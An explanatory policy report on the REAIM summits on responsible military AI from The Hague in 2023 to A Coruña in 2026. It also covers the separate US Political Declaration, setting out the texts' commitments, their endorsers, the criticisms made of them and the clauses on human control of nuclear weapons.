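# The REAIM summits on military AI, from The Hague in 2023 to A Coruña in 2026

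## The Hague, February 2023: why the summit was called and what the Call to Action says

The REAIM summits are international meetings on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. The name is short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023, and governments met again in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit produced a document for states to endorse. Endorsing it expresses political support but creates no legal duty.

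### Military AI and the talks on autonomous weapons

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it involves no weapon. Armies use AI to plan supplies and search satellite images. They also use decision-support systems, software that analyses data or recommends actions to a human commander, such as which targets to strike. By the time of the first summit, Ukraine was already using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting against Russia, the Reuters correspondent Sterling (2023) reported in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*.

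Autonomous weapons, popularly "killer robots", are a much smaller category: weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The boundary is hard to draw. In October 2022 the Dutch defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, discussed the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles. Its crew decides where to point it and whether it may react automatically, and can stop it again. Ollongren therefore did not count it as autonomous, according to the record of the debate, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). (The Tweede Kamer is the lower house of the Dutch parliament.)

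International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies to all of these systems. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It is unclear how a commander can meet those duties when software has found the target or a weapon chooses it.

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts has a mandate there for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Dutch foreign and defence ministers explained in a June 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer that data analysis, intelligence work and decision support fall outside that mandate (*Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2023). Valstar, a liberal MP, had similarly argued in the October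 2022 debate that the CCW dealt with limited categories of clearly identifiable weapons, while AI had far wider uses, many of them civilian as well as military.

Progress was slow even on autonomous weapons. The CCW decides by consensus (Van Dijk and Hammelburg, *Motie van de leden Jasper van Dijk en Hammelburg*, 2022), so a single state can block a result. In April 2023 the ministers conceded in written answers to parliament that states had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, on the meaning of "meaningful human control", or on the need for a ban (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2023).

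### From a Dutch motion to a summit

The summit goes back to a Dutch parliamentary motion that did not mention AI. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, introduced on 24 April 2019 during a debate on the collapse of the INF Treaty, a missile agreement between the United States and Russia, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) warned of new weapons that were cheap, easy to make and able to kill on an unprecedented scale. They argued that such weapons could count as weapons of mass destruction and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They proposed that the government join like-minded countries in pressing for a treaty or other binding rules on the production, deployment, spread and use of these weapons. The house adopted the motion on 14 May, and only Forum for Democracy voted against it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland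 hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag* (2019). A few months later, Koopmans gave drones and killer robots as examples in an exchange with the foreign minister, published as Koopmans and Blok's *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019).

Press reports from the summit give a different year for the motion. DutchNews.nl, in *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), dated it to 2021, and Courthouse News wrote of a 2021 letter from parliament to the ministries. The 2021 letter was from the foreign minister, Ben Knapen, to parliament. Dated 11 October and published by the Dutch central government (Rijksoverheid) as *Voortgang uitvoering motie Koopmans* (2021), it explained how the government meant to carry out the motion. Knapen announced an international conference on AI for late 2022 and hoped for a concrete step towards agreements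 on "normative frameworks" within existing international law.

The aims shrank further as the date approached. In a second letter to the Tweede Kamer in July 2022, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), the ministers moved the conference to early 2023 and said its purpose was a shared international agenda. By then they were discussing possible political results with 17 countries. In January 2023, according to the Rijksoverheid's *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023), they wanted a final declaration and called the summit a first step in setting an agenda. The motion had demanded binding rules on new weapons of mass destruction. The government still described international agreements as its eventual goal, but it no longer expected the conference to produce them.

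Knapen invited more than governments partly because most AI development takes place in the civilian economy, and the companies and universities that build the technology know things that diplomats do not. He also wanted a level playing field for Dutch firms and hoped to keep the country's technological lead. The defence ministry needed AI for its own forces, and the July 2022 letter promised to balance the risks against the military benefits. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals*, open from September to November 2022, therefore invited industry, academia and civil society to run their own sessions.

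The same document contained a note that concerns about LAWS belonged in "the appropriate fora". In the July letter, the ministers had stated more explicitly that they did not intend the conference to reach decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. Two MPs objected in the October debate. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party wanted autonomous weapons on the summit's agenda, and Salima Belhaj of the liberal party D66 wanted the Netherlands to start a parallel treaty process with willing states. She cited cluster munitions, where a group of countries had gone ahead and then tried to persuade others. The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, replied that a ban made sense only if almost every country accepted it and inspectors could verify it in practice. He added that the February conference would come nowhere near even half-solving the problem.

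### Two days at the World Forum

The summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries attended, and 80 governments sent delegations, according to the ministers' June 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer. The organisers had planned for 1,000 to 1,500 people. They did not invite Russia, which had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier. Sterling reported that Ukraine did not attend either.

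The summit had more than 45 break-out sessions, most of them run by outside organisations. The subjects included bias in data, drone swarms, cyber defence and the role of AI in nuclear command and control. The sessions also covered AI in autonomous weapons, an issue the government had kept out of the negotiations in deference to the CCW. Companies showed robot dogs, and Amnesty International asked visitors to sign a petition for a ban on killer robots.

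Hoekstra said at the close of the summit that AI was "much more about risk management" than traditional arms control (*Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, 2023). That view fits the kind of document the governments had just agreed on. South Korea offered to host the next summit, and the Government of the Netherlands announced a Global Commission of experts to continue the work. The United States presented its own Political Declaration, separate from REAIM.

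### What the 25 points commit states to

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* is four pages long. In points 1 to 16, the endorsers mostly recognise, note or stress something. Points 17 to 25, under the heading "Our call to action", are mostly invitations to states, researchers and companies. Some of the more substantial wording is in the first part. In point 10, for instance, the endorsers affirm that states should handle the data behind AI systems lawfully and control its quality from the early design phase.

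In point 6, the endorsers say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use AI. They promise to try to keep people answerable for decisions, but the text does not specify whether a person must make each one. If a commander launched a weapon that then picked its own target, a state could hold the commander accountable for the result and consider its promise kept.

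In point 8, the endorsers acknowledge that a state that adopts AI too slowly may find itself at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough research, testing and assurance may cause unintended harm. They propose to exchange lessons on how to reduce both risks, but set no standard for sufficient testing. A government could cite the point to support either caution or buying faster than its rivals.

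In point 12 the endorsers reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The quoted phrase could be a warning that an operator with a few seconds to approve a target provides little real oversight, and that states should design systems and procedures accordingly. Courthouse News took it as a caveat, closer to an admission that people will sometimes be too slow to be involved. Minister Ollongren had given an example of that problem in October 2022, arguing that only systems that are partly autonomous can stop hypersonic missiles. Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, told the summit audience that a human always has to make the decision, but that "there are exceptions". Point 13 adds that operators should understand an AI system well enough to know its limits and the possible biases in its data.

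Point 19 invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI. It is probably the most practical item in the document, since a parliament or journalist can at least find out whether a government has written one. But there is no guidance on what a framework should contain, and no request to publish it. The Dutch defence ministry already had a data science and AI strategy when its government endorsed the point.

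The Call to Action prohibits nothing, sets no deadline and does not define military AI, autonomy or "responsible". It assigns no one to check what endorsers do. The word "weapon" appears in neither the preamble nor the 25 points. The text refers to "international law" and "international legal obligations" but does not name international humanitarian law, although safeguards for that law had been one of the government's stated aims in January. Even the invitation in point 23 for companies to share good practice makes an exception for national security and trade secrets.

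### Which states endorsed it

The reported number of endorsing countries varied by date. On 16 February, Hoekstra announced from the stage that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action, and the first news reports gave 60 or more. On 23 March, Teeratanabodee (2023) put the number at over 50 in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. The ministers told parliament "almost 60" on 11 April and "more than 50" on 23 June. Their June letter also referred MPs to a list of endorsers that the foreign ministry was keeping up to date.

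Any total from 51 to 59 fits both of the ministers' written statements, which deserve more weight than a figure announced within hours of the event. The ministers did not explain why the number had fallen, but the first count may have included delegations whose governments had not yet given formal approval.

The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action. In both April and June, the ministers named them as the most important players in the field. Teeratanabodee's partial list of endorsers adds France, Germany, Japan and Singapore. Israel attended the summit but did not sign, and Russia had no delegation there. On the closing day, Courthouse News counted about 20 countries that had attended without joining, for reasons that were not clear at the time. The Dutch government wrote in June that these countries' considerations varied and that it would keep them involved.

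### China's position

Sterling reported that Jian Tan, who spoke for China in The Hague, urged governments to reject any pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony" through AI, and to work on the subject through the United Nations. The first remark was presumably aimed at the United States, and the second raised the question of why a new forum outside the UN was necessary.

Neither remark was a reason for China to withhold its endorsement. The Call to Action does not limit what China may build or use, and does not require it to report to anyone. Valstar had complained in October 2022 that China accepted limits under the CCW only on the use of weapons, which left it free to design whatever it liked. China had even less to object to in the Call. In point 16 the endorsers invite companies, academics and civil society to contribute to discussions "at the multilateral level", which a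 government that prefers the UN can easily accept. The Dutch had also said from the start that existing UN bodies could take up the agenda. Staying away would have left the subject to a meeting in which the United States was taking part.

The same is largely true of the United States. Sterling noted that it and other powerful countries had been reluctant to accept legal limits on AI for fear of falling behind rivals. The presence of both powers on the list is therefore good evidence that they were willing to discuss military AI together, but little evidence that either was willing to restrain its own programmes.

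### The first criticisms and the Dutch reply

Human rights experts and academics immediately objected that the statement had no legal force and did not cover AI-guided drones or weapons that could kill without human intervention. They were right about the weapons. They also said the text left out the danger of AI escalating a conflict, which was an overstatement. The preamble mentions "unintended escalation", although none of the 25 points contains a measure against it.

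Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, thought the text might do harm. Dorsey told Reuters that states could develop military AI however they saw fit "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and argued to Courthouse News that the additional language made the route to a binding instrument less clear. The worry is that governments asked to negotiate a treaty can point to a declaration they have already endorsed, though in February 2023 there was no way to tell whether they would.

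Teeratanabodee, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, accepted that even a non-binding agreement is hard to reach and focused on what the next one should contain. Teeratanabodee suggested that supporters of the Call to Action could have promised national plans, whose progress the second summit could have reviewed. The analyst also wanted killer robots and logistics software treated separately, because they pose very different dangers to civilians, and complained that companies and non-governmental organisations had no part in drafting a document that stresses their involvement. The ministers wrote that they had consulted a group of states from all regions for a year and a half, and that the text also reflected conversations with business, academics and civil society. Their account of the drafting is milder than Teeratanabodee's but does not really contradict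 it.

The organisers replied most fully in April 2023, after the D66 member Hammelburg asked why the government had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. Hoekstra and Ollongren answered that REAIM was meant to raise the subject internationally and improve understanding of it, and so contribute to stronger regulation in time. They saw no conflict between the Call to Action and a ban. The Netherlands still wanted to use the CCW to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law and to regulate the rest. They wrote that support for negotiations elsewhere was limited and that all the major military powers belonged to the CCW. They doubted that a treaty without those powers could be effective.

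This explains well enough why a text meant to attract both the United States and China left out a ban. It is less convincing as a defence of the CCW, because the same ministers acknowledged that states there could not agree even on what an autonomous weapon is. Belhaj had already told Hoekstra in October that the Geneva route had been open for years and had not worked. Hoekstra did not dispute that it was difficult, but answered that countries would still eventually have to agree at the UN.

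## The US Political Declaration: announced in The Hague, separate from REAIM

On the second day of the Hague summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented her government's own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It listed twelve legally non-binding practices for armed forces. Jenkins invited all states to join the United States "in implementing international norms" on military AI, Malay Mail (2023) reported, and hoped the text could be "a focal point for international cooperation", according to The Independent. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* reported that the announcement shocked some of those present. The Declaration was formally separate from the Call to Action, and a state could endorse either one without the other.

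### Why the United States wrote its own text

Most of the Declaration's content was not new. The Pentagon had issued an AI strategy in 2018 and five ethical principles for AI in 2020. In January 2023, three weeks before the summit, it updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. An article in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), describes the Declaration as an international version of Pentagon and NATO texts.

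The United States was also defending a position in Geneva, where most states in the CCW talks wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and the US government preferred statements on how existing law applies to them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), a press release from the day of the announcement, traced the initiative to those talks. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, saw it as an attempt to set the tone of the debate as calls for a ban grew. Jenkins called the American approach "responsible speed", meaning that the armed forces should gain the benefits of AI while behaving safely and lawfully.

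The Call to Action was too general for the US government, which wanted to describe irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail", according to Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues' *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a student research project for the UN's disarmament research institute. A year after the summit, Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, gave another reason in an interview for Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). She said conferences like REAIM include activists and other outside groups, whereas the Declaration let governments discuss their difficulties privately with each other.

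### What the two versions ask of states

The US government negotiated changes with other countries and, in November 2023, opened a revised version for endorsement with ten measures instead of twelve. The table compares these measures with the February practices, as listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. In a legal review, a state checks that a new weapon or method of warfare complies with international law before using it.

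| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | Adopt and implement the Declaration's own principles |
| Lawful use | "Effective steps, such as legal reviews" | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews"; also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior oversight | Senior officials oversee all high-consequence AI, including weapons | Much the same, "effectively and appropriately" |
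| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Proactive steps to minimise it |
| Care by personnel | Appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Documentation | Auditable methods, data sources and design procedures | The same, transparent to and auditable by relevant defence personnel |
| Training | Users and those who approve use understand a system's abilities and limits | The same, and they learn to resist automation bias |
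| Defined uses | Explicit, well-defined uses | Unchanged |
| Testing | Rigorous testing over the whole life cycle; monitoring of systems that keep learning | Almost unchanged |
| Unintended behaviour | Build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to shut a system down | "Appropriate safeguards", with those abilities as examples |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in decisions on use | No clause |
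| Further talks | Continue discussions, including on exports | A separate promise to continue discussions; exports not mentioned |

These measures are much closer to instructions than the Call to Action is. The Declaration's endorsers promise to test each system within its defined uses and throughout its service life, and to ensure that systems that keep learning do not lose their safety features. They also promise to train operators and the people who approve a system's use, and to release "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures. Unlike the Call, the Declaration names international humanitarian law and includes working definitions of AI and autonomy.

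The Declaration still leaves a lot of room for interpretation, since "appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of its ten measures. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who helped to develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, defend the word in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They point out that the Declaration covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons, so the strictness of testing has to depend on how serious a failure would be. Their example of senior oversight is Directive 3000.09, which requires high-level review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Endorsers do not have to copy that procedure, however. Each government decides for itself what is appropriate, and no outside body checks its decision.

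Depp was too generous in judging all the November changes, except the loss of the nuclear clause, to be either improvements or very minor. The new warning about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking, is a real addition. But the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" disappeared, and the ability to switch off a misbehaving system went from a design requirement to an example of a possible safeguard. The clause on documentation became both stronger and narrower. Depp welcomed its demand for transparency, but Steene and Jenks explain that this applies only inside a country's own defence establishment, so parliaments, courts and allies gain no right to see the documentation.

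### The nuclear clause

The February version of the US text said that humans should stay in control of and involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers the information and advice a leader receives as well as the launch order. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

According to Depp, many of the countries that signed were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. Depp does not name the countries or cite a document. The Declaration does not explain the omission, and the commentary by Steene and Jenks does not discuss it. Depp's account is plausible, since most endorsers have no nuclear weapons, but it does not mean that such states could never accept limits. Very similar wording returned in the Blueprint for Action that the Seoul summit produced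 in 2024.

The omission did not change US policy. The Biden administration had already made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and in a joint paper with France and the United Kingdom, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower statement that does not cover the information behind the decision. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out. The Arms Control Association says the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for putting the principle into practice.

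### Endorsers and their meetings

For more than eight months, the United States could not name another endorser. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) called the first version a unilateral statement and urged the government to seek support from its closest allies. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsers. Steene and Jenks counted 32 states, and Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, counted 31, probably because only one of the figures includes the United States. The U.S. State Department (2023) listed 45 partners on 13 November, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported a total of 47 states about a week later. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024. The total reached 54 in March, and by October the U.S. Department of Defense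 was reporting almost 60, including the United States.

As of March 2024, more than half of the endorsers were European, but the list also included Japan, Singapore, Malawi and Libya. Russia was not on the November list, and Wang noted China's absence in the South China Morning Post. There is no public sign that either has joined since. Unlike the Call to Action, the Declaration would have required China to adopt practices modelled on the Pentagon's and to publish information about doing so.

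The endorsers held their first plenary meeting in March 2024 at the University of Maryland, outside Washington. Breaking Defense reported that 46 endorsing governments took part and another 14 countries observed, with more than 150 representatives in all. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the principles into policy, and a Pentagon official demonstrated an online toolkit for assessing AI projects.

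The meeting set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the assurance group, which dealt with defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the accountability group, which dealt with training, documentation and proper care by personnel. Austria, at first without a partner, led the oversight group, which covered legal reviews, the role of senior officials and bias. The groups had a year before a second plenary, planned for 2025 at a location not yet decided.

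### The arguments over its value

Campaigners for a treaty were hostile to the declaration from the start. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), Stop Killer Robots ranked its commitments, alongside Russia's, among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN discussions. The coalition also pointed out that the announcement came a week before Latin American and Caribbean governments were due to meet in Costa Rica, where it expected them to call for treaty negotiations. One of the coalition's officials accused the United States of trying to "radically undermine" the effort to get a treaty.

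The Declaration's endorsers promise to promote it "without prejudice" to related talks elsewhere, and Austria's involvement suggests that a government could in practice support both the Declaration and those talks. In 2018, Austria joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the CCW negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Six years later, it was leading one of the Declaration's working groups.

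In November 2026 the US government still opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons and backed voluntary guidelines instead, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). The critics were therefore right that American officials saw voluntary standards as an alternative to a treaty. But the United States had opposed a ban for years before Jenkins spoke in The Hague, so the Declaration can hardly have caused that opposition.

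Kahn values the Declaration because, unlike a treaty on autonomous weapons, it covers every military use of AI. She calls it the most comprehensive confidence-building measure between states on military AI. Such measures are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding, which matters because an AI system that fails in a crisis could easily look like a deliberate attack.

Kahn's Cold War examples, however, include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which worked because both rivals took part. The Declaration includes the United States and its partners but none of their rivals. It may make their systems safer, which would also benefit an adversary, but it gives them no information about Chinese or Russian practice. Depp made the related criticism that talking only to states that already agree does little to change behaviour.

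When critics complained that the text was not binding, the usual reply was that the follow-up would give it substance. Madeline Mortelmans, then an acting assistant secretary of defence, insisted after the first plenary that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". Much therefore depended on whether the meetings continued. Kahn had also written that the endorsers needed a way to measure progress.

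### Since January 2025

The United States appears to have issued no official statement withdrawing or reaffirming its endorsement since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and there appears to be no public report of the second plenary. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States was "stepping back" from leadership in this area. They suggested that REAIM could take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under the Declaration. The text has no expiry date, so the endorsements presumably still stand, but the process around it looks dormant.

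The new administration objected to international bodies but had little reason to object to the declaration's content, some of which goes back to the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted during Trump's first term. As Grantland and colleagues note, the White House complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that too many of these bodies' efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations. In February 2026, the United States declined to endorse REAIM's Pathways to Action.

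At home, the emphasis moved to speed. Grantland and colleagues describe an "AI-first" Pentagon that plans to use AI in everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In June 2026 Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). None of this openly contradicts the Declaration, which does not call for slower adoption.

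Some of the Declaration's measures are nevertheless becoming harder to apply. Grantland and colleagues report that US forces used Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, in the operation to capture the former Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though the details remain unconfirmed. The Declaration calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", but such a model can do almost any task involving text. The Pentagon could still comply by defining and testing each task separately, but that would take time, and the new policy is meant to save time.

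Others in Washington have started looking to Congress to limit military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported a first step in July 2026. In October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safety, ethical and legal safeguards in the annual defence bill. Unlike the Declaration, a statute would be legally binding, but it would apply only to the Pentagon.

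After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This appears to go further than the Declaration, which requires training for the people who use AI but not human involvement in every decision. The agreement also includes China. But Bessent was describing it to a television channel, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to writing general instructions beforehand.

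## Seoul, September 2024: the Blueprint for Action, and the expert report that followed

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea organised it, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Representatives of 96 countries attended, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). On the closing day, 61 states endorsed the 20-point Blueprint for Action.

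### Preparations and endorsers

In the first half of 2024 the organisers held regional workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online one for Europe and North America. South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore co-hosted the Asian meeting, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024). Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies argues in the school's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the workshops gave smaller and poorer countries a voice and a chance to think through their own positions. Participants stressed capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the expertise and institutions to govern military AI, and two of the Blueprint's points deal with it. But consultation did not always lead to support. In Southeast Asia,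 only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025.

The summit had three plenary sessions, one for each part of the Blueprint, and 47 break-out sessions, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. South Korean companies demonstrated military AI and promoted their products in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel.

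The endorsers included the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Ukraine had been absent from The Hague. By September 2025 the Blueprint had 63 endorsers, compared with 58 for the Call to Action, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission (GC REAIM). China had endorsed the Call to Action but did not endorse the Blueprint.

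### Peace and security: points 1 to 6

The Blueprint, the summit's outcome document (REAIM, 2024), begins with the effects of AI on international security. Endorsers recognise that AI could make attacks more precise, help protect civilians and make arms control easier to verify. They also recognise the risks of biased data, misuse, an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict.

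Point 4 of the Blueprint for Action lists five uses that "could" deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Call to Action had not mentioned weapons. Including decision-support systems matters at least as much as including weapons, because they fall outside the mandate of the CCW talks in Geneva, even though a commander may rely on one to choose whom to attack. Point 4 is a first step towards treating dangerous uses differently from logistics software, as Teeratanabodee had asked after the first summit, but the Blueprint sets no special rules for any of the five.

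In point 5, endorsers stress that neither states nor terrorist groups should use AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. They also call it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" broadens the clause to cover the information leaders rely on. For example, if software wrongly classifies a radar signal as an incoming missile, a president may still give the launch order in person, but on the basis of that error.

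The wording is almost the same as in the nuclear clause that the United States had dropped from its Political Declaration. The Blueprint for Action adds that its clause is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", probably to reassure countries that feared legitimising the weapons. It does not explain what human control requires in practice. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has found that states generally agree on the principle of human control in nuclear decisions but not on how to define or apply it.

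### Implementation: points 7 to 12

The second part has the most to do with how armed forces should behave. Endorsers affirm in point 7 that military AI must comply with international law, including international humanitarian law, which the Call to Action had not named. In point 9 they acknowledge six conditions of responsible use:

- AI applications should be ethical and centred on people.
- Armed forces must apply AI in accordance with national and international law.
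- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.
- Safeguards should make systems reliable and reduce the risk of malfunctions, bias and unintended consequences.
- Humans should stay appropriately involved in development, deployment and use, including through measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force".
- The relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what a system produces.

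The third condition is firmer than its equivalent in the Call to Action, whose endorsers promised only to "work to ensure" that humans remained responsible. The fifth is new in substance because it covers people's role in using force as well as who answers for the result. But "appropriate" leaves governments as much room for interpretation here as in the Political Declaration. The last condition is hard to meet with modern machine learning because even developers often cannot explain its results. It also presents trust as good, despite the danger of automation bias.

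In point 10, endorsers commit to "further discussions" and dialogue on measures such as rigorous testing, continuous monitoring, training and national oversight, but not to the measures themselves. The Blueprint is therefore weaker on testing than the Political Declaration, in which governments promise to test their systems throughout their service life.

Point 11 encourages legal reviews, confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to conduct legal reviews. Harjani points out that few countries have the capacity to conduct them and that the protocol does not prescribe a procedure. AI is also harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology, not a physical object that a lawyer can assess once.

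Endorsers stress in point 12 that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside research and innovation without hampering them. This presumably reassured governments worried about falling behind. The Call to Action was more candid, acknowledging that a state could adopt AI either too slowly or too early. A commander who needs a system next month may have to choose between getting it on time and testing it thoroughly enough to show that it works.

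### Future governance: points 13 to 20

The last part is mainly about how to continue the discussion. Endorsers want a shared understanding of the technology, an inclusive discussion that respects countries' different security concerns, and a "flexible, balanced, and realistic" approach. They commit to cooperating more on capacity-building and to continuing the dialogue, which they call "a task of generations". Point 17 lists the stages of data management that need rules, from collection to deletion, but leaves the rules to further discussions.

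The word "commit" introduces only three of the 20 points, and in all three the commitment is to talk or cooperate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, nevertheless told Reuters that governments were "getting more towards action". Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that he mentioned risk assessments, conditions such as human control, and ways of building confidence. The Blueprint supports his claim about conditions, but it does not describe a risk assessment, and it encourages confidence-building without explaining how to do it. Like the Call to Action, it contains no prohibition, deadline or system for checking compliance.

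### Why China and others did not endorse

China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministerial discussion, but did not endorse the Blueprint. Lee counted China among roughly 30 governments that attended without endorsing it, although the attendance figure of 96 suggests there were 35. India and Israel were also among them. As in 2023, the organisers had not invited Russia.

When journalists asked about the summit, the foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not explain why China had not endorsed the Blueprint (Fox News, 2024). She said the delegation had set out China's principles of AI governance, and referred to the Global Initiative for AI Governance that Xi Jinping had proposed in October 2023. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, urged the major powers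 to be "prudent and responsible", to respect other countries' security concerns and to prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk assessments and staff training. Little of this conflicts with the Blueprint. The same article accused foreign media of having "hyped" China's absence from the list.

Some media linked China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint to nuclear weapons. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) both focused on the nuclear clause. That clause was only part of one of the Blueprint's 20 points, and neither headline was based on a Chinese statement objecting to it.

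Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that both had affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner, the phrase Ma had used in Seoul.

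The principle of human control is therefore unlikely to have kept China from endorsing the Blueprint, but the wording could have. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint also covers actions that inform that decision and carry it out. A government that wanted to use AI for early warning could accept the Lima statement but hesitate over the Blueprint.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also suggested that China wanted to compete with the United States without restrictions, especially since American export controls had limited its access to advanced chips, and that it preferred UN-led frameworks to agreements it saw as dominated by the West. Neither explains what had changed since 2023. China endorsed the Call to Action that year even though the main chip controls dated from October 2022 and its representative in The Hague had asked for talks at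 the UN. The Blueprint would not have restricted China's military programmes either.

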